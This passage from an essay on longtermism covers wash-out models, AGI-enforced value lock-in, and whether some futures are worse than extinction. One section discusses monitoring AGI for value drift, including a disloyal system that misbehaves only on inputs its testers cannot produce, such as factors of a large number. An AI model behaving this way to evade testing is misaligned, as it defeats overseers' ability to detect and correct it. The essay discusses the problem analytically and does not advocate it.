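The philosopher Christian Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), models wash-out with random events that cancel the effects of earlier actions. Suppose campaigners win a constitutional right. Their campaign stops making a difference if a later government abolishes the right. It also stops making a difference after fifty years if the country would have adopted the same right by then anyway. Lasting influence therefore requires both the better state and the worse one to be stable. When the aim is survival, the cancelling events are later extinctions and the arrival of replacement civilisations.

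Tarsney assumes that these events happen at a constant average rate of $r$ per year. The chance that none has happened by year $t$ is $e^{-rt}$, and the average wait for the first is $1/r$ years. If an action raises the probability of the better state by $p$, and that state is better than the alternative by $u(t)$ per year, the action's expected long-run value is

$$EV = p\int_0^{t_f} u(t)\,e^{-rt}\,dt$$

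where $t_f$ is the time after which nobody can survive any longer.

If humanity never leaves the Solar System, $u$ stays constant and the value is roughly $pu/r$. In that case, if the cancelling events are ten times rarer, the action is about ten times as valuable. But if civilisation spreads through space in every direction at a steady speed, the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time. An effect that lasts ten times as long then reaches up to a thousand times as many stars, so the action can be ten thousand times as valuable.

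Tarsney's worked example is a grant of $1 million for reducing existential risk. On deliberately pessimistic assumptions, the grant raises the chance of surviving the next thousand years by about one in 50 trillion. The table compares its value with that of a $1 million grant for public health, which Tarsney estimates would provide 10,000 years of healthy life. A value of 1 means the two grants are equally good.

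| Cancelling events per year | Average wait | Value if humanity spreads through space | Value if it stays in the Solar System |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 years | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million years | 47 million | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 million years | 1.5 billion | 0.1 |

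If humanity spreads through space, reducing existential risk is the better use of the money as long as cancelling events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years. If it doesn't spread, they have to happen less often than about once every 83 million years.

The same calculation works for changes in values, and Tarsney suspects that $r$ is higher for them than for survival. A later generation can undo a reform fairly easily, or achieve it after an earlier generation has failed. Suppose that cancelling events come once every million years for survival and once every 10,000 years for a change in values. Even if the change mattered as much per year as survival itself, survival would be worth about 14 million times as much in an expanding civilisation. (In one that stayed in the Solar System, it would be worth 100 times as much.)

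This large advantage depends on being sure that the change in values will fade. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the change gets locked in and becomes as durable as survival. Its expected value is then at least 10% of survival's, because the durable case outweighs all the others. Tarsney defends longtermism similarly. A one-in-a-thousand chance of expansion into space, combined with a one-in-a-thousand chance that cancelling events are as rare as one in a million years, is enough to make the grant for reducing existential risk at least 47 times as good as the public health grant. Tarsney is uneasy about letting such tiny probabilities decide what to do. That concern would apply to a one-in-a-billion chance of lock-in, but not to a 10% chance.

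Even if some changes can last, people have to know which ones will. Tarsney imagines someone who knows the true probability of every possible outcome of each action. This person could write a book of instructions for putting civilisation on a better course, with enough new theorems and accurate predictions to convince the people in power to follow it. So if we can't improve the far future, it is probably because we don't know enough about the effects of our actions.

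### Making values last

In the past, rulers died, their successors wanted different things, and the officials and soldiers who carried out orders had goals of their own. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, could remove these causes of change.

Forethought's essay describes how a single power that dominates the world might enforce a constitution forever. It would first train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It would then let the AGI run the country, or build all military and police AI to obey the constitution and consult the AGI about unclear cases. It would store copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that determine how the system behaves, in many places. Because the systems in daily use would change as they learn, the government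 would regularly reload the original AGI to check that their goals had not changed. MacAskill compares this to conjuring up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court.

Storing the founders' minds on computers would prevent later generations from misreading or quietly abandoning the founders' intentions. Writing preserves too little for that. For instance, nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a new technology, but people could ask a stored mind. Computers can also correct copying errors by comparing several copies and using the majority value for each bit. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of getting a given bit wrong, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03% of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001%. The government would keep the copies far apart so that a single meteor couldn't damage them all.

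However, perfect storage doesn't stop an AI system from changing its values as it learns. A system has to learn in order to be useful, and if its goals are tangled up with everything else it knows, as human values seem to be, new experiences might shift them. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest resetting systems often and having less experienced copies supervise the others. For an important decision, the institution could start many fresh copies, brief each one differently and take a vote. If some argument kept turning the copies against the constitution, the institution could block that argument or even stop all progress in philosophy. This could preserve values that wouldn't survive scrutiny.

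Testing could also miss a disloyal system that misbehaves only when it receives an input its testers can't produce, such as the factors of a very large number. Supervisors could watch for unusual inputs like this, or try to read the system's goals from its internal computations, but it isn't clear how well this would work.

All of this requires somebody to solve the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to have the goals their makers intend. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think that lock-in needs only an easier version of it, because the AI doesn't have to be smarter than humans and a dominant institution can use slow and expensive methods, since it can ban competing systems. If nobody solves even that version, they expect misaligned AI to end up ruling the world, so human politics would probably not carry on as usual.

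Rulers might also never need successors if medicine ended ageing or people could run their minds on computers. *AGI and Lock-in* cites Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Forethought's essay describes a hypothetical Stalin who uploads his mind in the 1950s and fills the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself.

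But an analysis by Anders Sandberg, also cited in *AGI and Lock-in*, indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons, so immortality would help them little unless they could also prevent coups and invasions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also note that copies of a human mind, such as the copies of Stalin, could come into conflict if each pursued its own happiness.

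Mortal rulers could get a similar result by choosing the values of the next generation. Max Planck suggested that science advances largely because older scientists die and newcomers hold better views, and MacAskill thinks moral progress may work the same way. After AGI, most new beings will probably be AI systems whose makers can choose their preferences. A dictator who designed every subject to approve of the regime wouldn't need a secret police. Even without a dictator, today's prevailing morality could last indefinitely if everyone built it into their creations. This seems less likely if makers disagree about morality, or if some deliberately leave their creations free to work out their own views.

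People who could edit their own beliefs and preferences might also prevent themselves from changing their minds. A religious zealot might choose to be incapable of doubt, and a party member might prove their loyalty by making it irrevocable. Social pressure could lead many others to make themselves permanently abhor whatever their community condemns. Some might give themselves a desire that includes its own preservation, such as a wish to obey a certain teacher and to keep having that wish. MacAskill worries about this mainly if the people who do it will hold power for an extremely long time. People who can't admit mistakes may find it difficult to keep power that long while they have rivals who can.

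### Removing outside disruption

New technology has often changed values. Agriculture brought people together in larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Such changes would end at technological maturity, when a civilisation has discovered essentially everything it could. An advanced civilisation could also protect itself better from natural disasters. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten the whole world mainly by filling the air with dust that blocks sunlight, and AI systems could run on nuclear power until the dust cleared.

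Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a dominant coalition could lock in its values before technological maturity, even though maturity may be a long way off and many disruptive inventions could come first. They argue that if the coalition already has as many loyal AI workers and soldiers as it wants, no invention is likely to favour one set of values so strongly that a powerless group could defeat the coalition.

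Concentrated power would end disruption by outsiders and rebels. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before losing a world war, and the Aztec Empire lasted about a century before the Spanish and their local allies conquered it. Outsiders can also weaken a regime by example. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. A world government would have no such neighbours, and AI soldiers that shared its goals wouldn't join a coup. If AI became cheap enough, the government could even assign a human-level system to watch each citizen.

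A world dictator might still choose to give up power or reconsider their values. MacAskill thinks this is less likely than it sounds, since dictators don't have to justify themselves to anyone or listen to opposing views. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because one successful hack might do worldwide damage when power is so centralised. Stronger aliens could also overthrow such a system, though probably not for a very long time.

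Values could last without a world government if defence were much easier than attack. If nobody could conquer a settled star system, whoever settled it first could keep it indefinitely. How star systems were first allocated would then matter enormously. If each system went to whoever reached it first, the groups that were most powerful when settlement began would own nearly everything. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time.

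Defensive advantages have never lasted before. New weapons overcame castles, and later trenches. Hutchinson also expects people to launch the first probes fairly early, so faster ones could overtake them, although she thinks a large speed-up in technology might change this. Even with secure borders, the owners of a star could change their minds or trade it away, unless they had also fixed their values in some other way.

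None of these mechanisms seems sufficient alone, but each could make up for weaknesses in the others. Immortality would not protect a dictator from a coup, but loyal AI soldiers could. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are fairly confident that institutions could preserve information and that a dominant one could defend itself, but less sure about alignment and drift. They are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could stagnate. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. That is a lot of confidence in technologies nobody has built, and even if such an institution is feasible, people may never want to build it.

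### Lock-in escape velocity

Lock-in could be achieved in stages. Forethought's essay describes a hypothetical world government whose leaders can very probably stay in power for 10 years. They use that time to make another 20 years in power very likely, then use those 20 years to secure a further 40. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity. If each term is twice as long as the one before, 17 terms add up to more than a million years.

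However, the leaders have to get through every term. If they had a 10% chance of losing power in each, their chance of lasting all 17 would be only 17%. If the risk started at 10% but halved each time, their chance would be 81%, and further terms would hardly reduce it. So the terms have to get longer and the risk per term has to keep shrinking. In Tarsney's model, $r$ would then fall over time instead of staying constant.

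Lock-in is also easier to begin if it happens gradually. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that the first leaders wouldn't have to pay the full cost, have all the technology or even decide which values to lock in. They might start by making society more stable in general and become more certain about their values over the following centuries, so lock-in might not happen at any single moment.

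MacAskill thinks it is probably already possible to reach lock-in escape velocity, and suggests that the American Founding Fathers might have done so. The US Constitution has kept their liberal values alive in a recognisable form for over two centuries. If the United States were first to build superintelligence, and AGI-enforced institutions then preserved those values, the Founders would have shaped the very long-term future in a direction they would have liked. But they could hardly have foreseen how this would happen, so even this example doesn't show that people can predict which of their actions will last.

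### History, competition and new technology

Civilisation has been in constant flux so far, which seems like good evidence that it will continue to be. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins but always ends with the ball in one slot. The comparison shows that flux can end, but not whether it will last another century or another million years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman take the more useful approach of looking at what caused past changes and asking whether those causes will persist. They don't claim that their list of causes is complete, and a single important cause missing from it could be enough to undo a lock-in.

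Schliesser doubts that history moves from early plasticity to later rigidity. He objects that *What We Owe the Future* has no measure of plasticity and little evidence that the present is unusually malleable, while MacAskill himself sometimes describes modern culture as homogeneous. MacAskill's example of plasticity is China's Hundred Schools of Thought, a period when many philosophies competed. Schliesser observes that this period is also called the Warring States, and concludes that the absence of empire helps different values coexist. He would pay more attention to the institutions that preserve this diversity. If Schliesser is right that the world is already less malleable than MacAskill thinks, its values may be harder to improve, but that is no reason to expect them to fade.

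Schliesser also argues that technology is often neutral between competing values. Writing let some ideas influence people for thousands of years, but it also led to a great many new ones. This is a good reason to doubt that AI by itself will make everyone's values more similar. But an AI system, unlike a book, could enforce one set of values.

*AGI and Lock-in* claims that an institution could last for millions of years if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up. Schliesser's strongest objection is that such an agreement is utopian, since it would require something close to world peace while climate change puts the great powers under growing stress.

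Lock-in may also happen in other ways. MacAskill expects that if AI starts to speed up its own development, even a small lead could become decisive, and one country or alliance could dominate the others without their consent. Several countries might each lock in their own values at home. They might also sign treaties that AI systems on both sides would enforce, though each side would need a way to verify the goals of the other's AI.

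Competition might prevent lock-in even if nobody intended to change their values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson agrees with MacAskill that preventing extinction matters a lot, but disagrees with him about lock-in. In 1998, Hanson had described a future in which widely varying groups settle space and selection favours some over others. Frank Lantz reports in *Tales from the Drift Wars* that Hanson now treats fears of AI doom as part of a broader fear of the future and of changing values.

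Selection between groups could slowly but powerfully reshape values. If one group grows by 2% a year and another spends a little more on its citizens and grows by 1.9%, the first group's size relative to the second rises about 2.7-fold in a thousand years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman answer that AI systems with different ultimate goals might be equally good at gathering resources and defending themselves. A group with generous values could expand as fast as a ruthless one if it were willing to wait to enjoy the results. If defence is easy, the competition also ends once groups have claimed all the available stars, because whoever owns them at that point can keep them.

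Hutchinson objects that technological breakthroughs have often shifted the balance of power and erased the effects of earlier actions, and that advanced AI should bring unusually rapid breakthroughs. MacAskill agrees that the change would be enormous, but thinks it would give leaders strong reasons to secure their power. Widespread surveillance, for example, could help them prevent attacks with new bioweapons, and would also help them stay in charge.

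They could both be right, with a period of upheaval before lock-in. The effects of what people do today would then have to survive the upheaval. MacAskill told the symposium that he expects most of the long-term impact of today's choices to come through a "billiards dynamic", in which a choice now affects a lock-in event later. Suppose a new norm about the rights of digital minds has a 3% chance of washing out each year. It would have a 54% chance of surviving for 20 years but only a 5% chance of surviving for 100. So people today have much more influence over lock-in if it comes soon.

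### What else would wash out?

Anyone who thinks the influence of early values always fades should also doubt the long-term case for preventing AI takeover, which depends on the AI's civilisation remaining worse than a human one. If human values and AI values both drift unpredictably, it may eventually make no expected difference whether humans or AI controlled the world in 2100.

Human rulers with access to AGI could preserve their values by the same methods as an AI system. This weakens a sceptic's reply that an AI system's values would stay fixed because it could copy its goals exactly and would never grow old. The sceptic has a better reply if the AI systems wouldn't be conscious, since ordinary political change is unlikely to turn a world of unconscious machines into one that contains anybody who matters. That reply assumes the machines would never create conscious beings.

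Millwood's point about space settlement raises a similar question for people who expect survival to become permanent, since whatever protects civilisation might also protect its ideas and social structures. Millwood added that it is still reasonable to think only survival will last.

Locked-in values are harder to preserve than humanity's survival. If 100 distant settlements each had an independent 10% chance of dying out over the next thousand years, the chance that all of them would die out is one in $10^{100}$. If they all survived, but each had an independent 10% chance of abandoning its founding values in that time, the chance that all of them would keep those values is only about 0.003%. One surviving settlement is enough to prevent extinction, whereas value lock-in requires the same values to remain dominant almost everywhere.

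Space settlement would therefore protect survival much better than it would protect any particular values, unless the settlers took extra precautions. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that each expedition could carry stable values and a fixed procedure for settling differences if two groups met again. Millwood's comparison works better if a permanent world government ends the dangerous period. Such a government would keep civilisation safe by staying in power, and could also preserve its own values.

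### How likely is lock-in this century?

At the symposium, Mogensen asked MacAskill whether the case for shaping the future depends on lock-in being likely in the near term. MacAskill said he thinks lock-in this century is quite a bit more likely than extinction. He expects it to come from AGI-enforced institutions, including ones whose rulers never die, or from star systems that are easy to defend. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction is at least as likely, though he said he hadn't thought about it much and it might depend on what counts as lock-in.

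They may disagree partly because Mogensen doubts that another intelligent species would evolve after humans, which makes permanent extinction more likely. In the same discussion, MacAskill put the chance of extinction at only 1–5%, so lock-in could be several times as likely and still probably not happen.

Much depends on when AGI arrives. Forethought's essay, published in August 2025, cites forecasts from the website Metaculus that gave AGI, on one definition, a 77% chance of arriving by 2045 and 90% by 2100. Those forecasts are more than a year old, and AI has advanced quickly since then. They also don't cover how long it would take to make AGI reliable enough to enforce a constitution for thousands of years.

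Someone would also have to attempt lock-in. MacAskill thinks this is fairly likely, because people in power have often tried to entrench their beliefs. In the thirteenth century, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect, killed about 200,000 of them, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. Leaders who expected to live indefinitely would also have selfish reasons to hold on to power. Even people with good intentions might feel that they had to act before fascists did. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow that almost nobody might want to build an institution whose goals they couldn't later change.

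If a society has some fixed chance of entering a stable state each year, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, the chance is less than 10% within a century, about 63% within a thousand years, and more than 99.99% within ten thousand. This is a good argument that lock-in will happen at some point, but it gives people today little reason to think they will be the ones to influence it.

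MacAskill's most precise estimate is that events this century will reduce the expected variance in the value of the future by about a third. Variance measures how widely the possible values are spread around their average. If $V$ is the value of the future and $I$ is what happens this century, the total variance splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(V) = \mathrm{Var}\big(E[V \mid I]\big) + E\big[\mathrm{Var}(V \mid I)\big]$$

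The first part is the variance that this century settles, and the second is what remains afterwards. For example, if the future is equally likely to be worth 0 or 100, the variance is 2,500. If events this century were equally likely to raise the probability of the good future to 79% or lower it to 21%, they would settle about a third of that variance. So the estimate leaves plenty of room for later generations to change course, but this would still be a very unusual century.

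MacAskill attributes most of the reduction to events other than human extinction or AI takeover, so these other events would settle more than a sixth of the total variance. He doesn't derive the figure from a model, and people may not be able to improve the far future by influencing the events that settle the variance. For example, a war between great powers might settle a large share without anyone today being able to tell which side's victory would make the far future go better.

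## Can a locked-in future be worse than extinction?

If values can last as long as extinction, bad ones could do more harm than extinction does. People often confuse the claim that some locked-in futures would be worse than an empty one with the claim that such futures are a greater danger than extinction. The second claim also depends on how likely those futures are.

Suppose the future is worth 50 units if nothing goes wrong and 0 if humanity goes extinct. A 2% risk of extinction then has an expected loss of 0.02 × 50 = 1 unit. A 0.1% risk of a locked-in future worth −100 units has an expected loss of only 0.001 × 150 = 0.15 units, even though that future would be much worse than extinction. At that probability, the locked-in future would have to be worse than −950 units for its expected loss to exceed that of extinction.

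A lock-in can also be the greater danger without being worse than extinction. If there were a 20% chance of the future getting stuck at 40 units instead of 50, the expected loss would be 2 units, twice the expected loss from extinction, even though a future worth 40 units is still well worth having.

Neither claim implies that survival is bad on average. If a surviving civilisation has a 0.1% chance of a hell worth −950 units and otherwise gets 50 units, its expected value is still 49. Someone who concludes that preventing extinction does long-run harm must believe that the bad futures, weighted by probability, outweigh the good ones.

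### Which futures fall below zero

*Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (Pettigrew, 2022) gives the clearest example of a future worse than extinction. In it, humanity survives for a billion years with about ten billion people alive at any time, and most of them live in unremitting pain, perhaps because a small oligarchy has enslaved them. Longtermists call the danger of suffering on at least this scale an astronomical suffering risk, or s-risk.

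A locked-in future could be worse than extinction even if nobody wanted to cause suffering. Factory farming causes enormous suffering because people want cheap meat, though hardly anyone involved wants the animals to suffer. Similarly, a technologically advanced civilisation might use vast numbers of digital minds as workers or simulation subjects without caring how they felt. Because software is easy to copy, there could be far more of these minds than there have ever been animals.

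Other locked-in futures would be worth almost nothing. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes a future in which people use cosmic resources to build endless temples to their favoured god. Nobody in this future suffers, but if the temples have no value in themselves, it is worth little more than a future without people.

A future can also be positive overall but much worse than it could have been. For example, a permanent autocracy might keep most of its subjects fairly comfortable while neglecting a miserable underclass. Whether that future is positive overall depends on how much weight the underclass's misery gets relative to everyone else's comfort.

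The answer depends on the theory of value. Let $G$ be the total welfare in lives worth living and $B$ the total net suffering in lives not worth living. On the total view, the future is worth $G - B$. On a view that gives suffering extra weight $w$, it is worth $G - wB$. On one kind of person-affecting view, creating happy people adds no value but creating miserable people is bad, so the future is worth $-B$. The table uses invented numbers, and an empty future is worth zero in every column.

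| Future | G | B | Total view | Suffering counts five times | New happy lives add nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing civilisation | 100 | 2 | 98 | 90 | −2 |
| Comfortable autocracy with an underclass | 40 | 10 | 30 | −10 | −10 |
| Endless temples | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Civilisation run on miserable digital workers | 10 | 60 | −50 | −290 | −60 |

Everyone who accepts one of these theories should want to avoid the last future. They disagree about the autocracy, which is good on the total view but worse than extinction on the other two. On the person-affecting view, even the flourishing civilisation is slightly worse than an empty universe, because a few of its people have terrible lives. Some defenders of person-affecting views avoid this result by holding that good lives can offset bad ones but add no further value.

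### Can happiness make up for suffering?

One reason to give suffering extra weight is that the total view otherwise leads to the Very Repugnant Conclusion, a problem raised by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. Anthony DiGiovanni, a critic of the case for preventing extinction, appeals to this problem. In one world, ten billion people have wonderful lives, each worth +100. In another, 100 billion people live in agony at −100 each, and 12 trillion others have lives barely worth living, at +1 each. The first world's total is 1 trillion. The second's is −10 trillion plus 12 trillion, or 2 trillion, so the total view ranks the second world higher.

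Counting suffering five times as much doesn't solve the problem, because it only raises the number of barely good lives needed from 12 trillion to about 52 trillion. DiGiovanni therefore takes seriously the stronger view that no amount of happiness can make up for sufficiently intense suffering. A big future will almost certainly contain some such suffering, so on this view it will almost certainly be worse than a truly empty one.

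Aaron Bergman defends this view in a report, written with Pilz and others, that attacks the case for extinction prevention. He thinks a perfectly rational and self-interested being would refuse a week of the worst possible torture, however much happiness it was offered in return. Holden Karnofsky has argued the opposite, because people sensibly accept a tiny risk of dying for a modest benefit. If a small benefit can justify a small risk of something terrible, he reasons, a large enough benefit should be able to justify the terrible thing itself. Bergman replies that death mostly takes away something good, which isn't the same as causing agony.

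This reply is not enough, because people also accept tiny risks of agony. Someone who drives across town for dinner slightly raises their chance of burning to death in a car. If no pleasure could ever make up for that, the trip would be a mistake however small the risk. The stronger view also needs a threshold at which suffering becomes impossible to outweigh, so a very slight increase in intensity could turn suffering that pleasure can outweigh into suffering that it can't. Still, it is hard to be confident that a trillion barely good lives make up for a population in agony, and giving suffering some extra weight is a reasonable response to that doubt.

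### Does creating happy people add value?

Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, told the debate-week symposium that he doubts the value of preventing extinction mainly because he thinks we should "make people happy, not make happy people". Extinction would be terrible for the billions of people alive today, whom it would kill. But if humanity survives, future beings could vastly outnumber them, and St Jules thinks it is better to help those future beings than to make sure they exist.

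One objection is that we can't help them either. Almost anything we do changes who meets whom and which children are born, so a policy that improves the far future will mostly replace one set of people with another. This is called the non-identity problem. St Jules prefers a wide person-affecting view, on which it is better for Alice to exist with a good life than for Bob to exist with a worse one, but not necessarily better for either to exist than for neither to exist. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem*, similarly argues that we are sometimes morally required to bring about lives with less suffering instead of different lives with more, even when all of these lives would be worth living.

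Mogensen replied with an argument against neutrality, the view that adding a happy person makes the world neither better nor worse. He credited the argument to the philosopher Teruji Thomas. It involves four possible outcomes. Each number is a person's lifetime welfare, and a dash means the person never exists.

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −2 | – | – |
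| B | 5 | – | 2 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2 | 2 | – |
| D | 5 | −2 | 6 | – |

B seems clearly better than A, because it has two people with decent lives in place of one whose life isn't worth living. Suppose it is better. B and C have the same number of people at the same levels of welfare, so they are equally good. C and D contain the same people, and total welfare is 9 in both, so a utilitarian about fixed populations should think D is at least as good as C. (Mogensen described D as having more welfare. Changing the 6 to a 7 would make that true, but the argument works either way.) So D is better than A. But D only adds a happy person to A, so neutrality implies that D is not better. Anyone who accepts neutrality and the other steps must therefore deny that B is better than A, which Mogensen considers absurd.

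One participant questioned the comparison between C and D. If the same three people already exist, it makes sense to compare their total welfare. But someone planning the population of an empty planet could reasonably choose C because it contains no miserable life. This participant also thought the ranking might depend on the planner's other options. For example, creating nobody might be better than creating C when D is also possible. Mogensen objected that outcomes can come about without anyone choosing them, in which case there is no set of options for the ranking to depend on.

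St Jules found the example fairly compelling as an argument against a single ranking of outcomes from best to worst, but he was more concerned with what is good or bad from each individual's perspective. Mogensen thought it much more plausible to deny that we have a duty to create happy people than to deny that their existence makes the world better. So the argument is a strong objection to neutrality about value, but someone who accepts it can still think that preventing future misery is a duty while filling the galaxy with happy people is optional. That person would have much less reason to prioritize preventing extinction.

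### Badness without a limit

Some people think there is a limit to how good the world can get. A solar system with a hundred billion wonderfully happy people may already seem close to perfect, and a second one just like it may not seem to make the world twice as good. It is harder to believe in a similar limit on how bad things can get.

*Beyond Existential Risk* tests this with a future called Common-sense Infernotopia, in which all the resources of the solar system support a huge number of beings who suffer excruciating pain throughout very long lives. A decision-maker can let this future happen or use a powerful technology. With probability $p$, the technology painlessly ends civilisation before the suffering begins. Otherwise, it produces an infernotopia with ten times as many beings.

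If ten times as many beings make the hell ten times as bad, using the technology is better when $10(1-p) < 1$, where $p$ is the chance of escape, so $p$ has to be more than 90%. (The essay gives the condition as $p$ below 0.1, where $p$ is evidently meant to be the chance of the larger hell.) This seems about right, or at least not obviously wrong. But if there were a limit to how bad things could be, a big enough hell would already be close to it. Making that hell ten times larger would then be hardly any worse, and even a small chance of escape would justify using the technology. It seems more plausible that one can always make a hell twice as bad by making it much bigger.

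Combining a limit on goodness with no limit on badness has a drastic consequence. Let the best possible future be worth 1, and suppose that one solar system devoted to suffering is worth −1. There are about $10^{22}$ star systems that a civilisation starting from Earth could reach, so the worst future is worth about $-10^{22}$. If $h$ is the probability of that future given survival, the expected value of surviving is at most

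$$(1-h)\times 1 - h\times 10^{22}$$

This is negative whenever $h$ is more than about one in $10^{22}$, roughly the chance of getting 73 heads in a row with a fair coin. Nobody could be confident that the risk is smaller than that.

*Beyond Existential Risk* uses this result as an objection to limits on value, since few people who believe in such limits would accept that survival is bad. The result also depends on a very tight cap on the good. If the value of happy star systems grew with the square root of their number, the best future would be worth $10^{11}$, and survival would be bad only if $h$ exceeded about one in 100 billion. If good and bad both grew in proportion to the number of star systems, survival would be bad only if a future of pure suffering were about as likely as one of pure happiness.

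A limit on goodness is attractive partly because it stops tiny chances of enormous benefits from dominating every decision. Leaving badness unlimited brings back the same problem, since a chance of one in $10^{22}$ now determines whether humanity should survive. Anyone who distrusts such tiny probabilities when they favour longtermism should distrust them here too.

### Is the future good in expectation?

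The philosopher Derek Parfit ended a major work published in 2011 by asking whether all of history, past and future, would be worth it. He leaned towards yes but wrote only that our descendants might make the future very good. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, asks the narrower question that matters for choosing between preventing extinction and shaping the future, which is whether it would be better for humanity to survive past some date than to die out by then. The answer depends on all future beings with moral status, including animals and digital minds, but not on past suffering, which is the same either way.

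The most thorough case for optimism is *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, published in 2018 by Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz. They first tried extrapolating from the present. Most people seem to find their lives worth living, but most farmed animals probably have bad lives, and many small wild animals die painfully soon after birth. Their model of a civilisation that takes animals into space gives a positive total if they weight each animal by its number of neurons, but a negative total if they use the square root of that number.

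The square root matters so much because it gives small animals far more weight. A human has about 86 billion neurons and a fruit fly about 100,000, so by neuron count one human matters as much as 860,000 flies. By the square root of neuron count, one human matters only as much as about 930 flies. Nobody knows which weighting is better, or whether either is sound. Brauner and Grosse-Holz acknowledge that changing other assumptions could reverse the answer again.

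They put more trust in an argument about motives. A powerful civilisation will shape the world to suit its preferences. Those preferences might resemble the ones we would have after careful reflection, or they might concern things we consider neutral. It seems much less likely that future people would want exactly what we most want to avoid. People who try to create joy should therefore outnumber those who try to create agony. Deliberate efforts should also produce much more welfare or suffering per unit of resources than side effects.

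For this to work, the ratio of kind to cruel efforts has to be higher than the ratio of harm per unit of cruelty to good per unit of kindness. If kind efforts receive 40 times as many resources, each unit of cruelty would have to do 40 times as much harm as a unit of kindness does good to cancel them out. Brauner and Grosse-Holz assume a ratio of 40 to 1 in one of their rough estimates of whether future people would relieve more suffering elsewhere in the universe than they would create. DiGiovanni thinks the ratio should be 10 to 1 at most, which reverses the result, though neither figure comes from data.

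DiGiovanni also doubts that good intentions would be enough. If a good life requires freedom, knowledge, friendship and much else, it is hard to create, whereas intense pain is bad by itself. The philosopher Thomas Hurka similarly holds that a world of mindless pleasure would be somewhat good, but a world of mindless pain would be terrible. Careless people may therefore create a lot of suffering and little of value. Someone in 1921 who expected moral progress to reduce the suffering that humans cause would have been badly wrong, because factory farming was about to expand.

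Wild animals complicate the comparison further, because many of them would survive a pandemic that killed every human. If most wild animals have bad lives, surviving humans could eventually help them, but they could also take wildlife to other planets or simulate it. DiGiovanni supposes a 0.0001% chance that this happens on the scale of a million Earths. In expectation, that chance adds one Earth's worth of wild-animal suffering, as much as humans could prevent by ending it all here.

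Even people who expect a human future to be bad may have a reason to prevent extinction, because a civilisation that replaced us might create a worse one. Suppose the human future is worth −1, and that with probability $p$ a replacement civilisation would create a future worth $-x$. Survival is then better than extinction only if $px > 1$. With MacAskill's estimate of a 75% chance of replacement, the replacement's future would have to be more than a third worse than ours. At 15%, it would have to be nearly seven times as bad. DiGiovanni adds that a replacement would arrive later and settle less of space, so its future would have to be even worse per region settled.

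Work to prevent extinction can also prevent smaller catastrophes. A pandemic or nuclear war is much more likely to cause a collapse from which humanity recovers than to kill everyone, and the survivors might rebuild with worse values. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate that preventing these smaller catastrophes adds about half as much long-term value as preventing extinction itself. This gives pessimists a good reason to support some of the same projects, although DiGiovanni points out that someone who mainly wanted peace and cooperation could promote those directly.

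Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that preventing extinction is good in expectation on most views that judge actions by their consequences. They think it is roughly neutral for someone who gives suffering very great weight, is confident in that judgement and has unusual values. The main exception is preventing AI takeover, which they think would probably be good even for such a person, since a misaligned AI would also settle space. Pilz and colleagues set out to argue against this conclusion, but one of them came to agree that survival is probably good, because advanced AI seems far more likely to aim at creating value than at creating suffering.

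Jacy Reese Anthis is less optimistic in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, an essay published by the Sentience Institute, which studies the expansion of moral concern. Anthis gives weight to humanity's progress against violence, oppression, disease and poverty, but combines several sets of estimates and concludes that the expected value of human expansion is not highly positive. Anthis doesn't claim that the future will be bad, but if its expected value is only slightly above zero, preventing extinction gains little, and there may be a lot of room to improve the future. Anthis therefore prioritizes improving the quality of the future over increasing its population.

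Perhaps nobody can know enough about the distant future to judge whether it would be worse than extinction. In *Axiological Cluelessness*, Kruus (2025) notes that estimates of the future's value often assume that people will have good lives for between 100 million and 10 billion years. But the accuracy of experts' political forecasts falls towards chance after about five years, and even population and climate projections rarely extend much beyond a century. Under strong cluelessness, we have no more reason to expect the distant future to be good than to expect it to be bad. Its expected value is then zero, and Kruus calculates that reducing existential risk does less good per dollar than certain global health charities.

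A weaker kind of uncertainty has much less effect if the future population is large enough. Suppose there is a 51% chance that average future lives will be good and a 49% chance that they will be equally bad. The expected value of those lives is then 2% of what it would be if they were certain to be good. On a cautious estimate of $10^{14}$ future lives, reducing extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth 20,000 good lives instead of a million. With $10^{24}$ lives, the same reduction would still be worth 200 trillion good lives.

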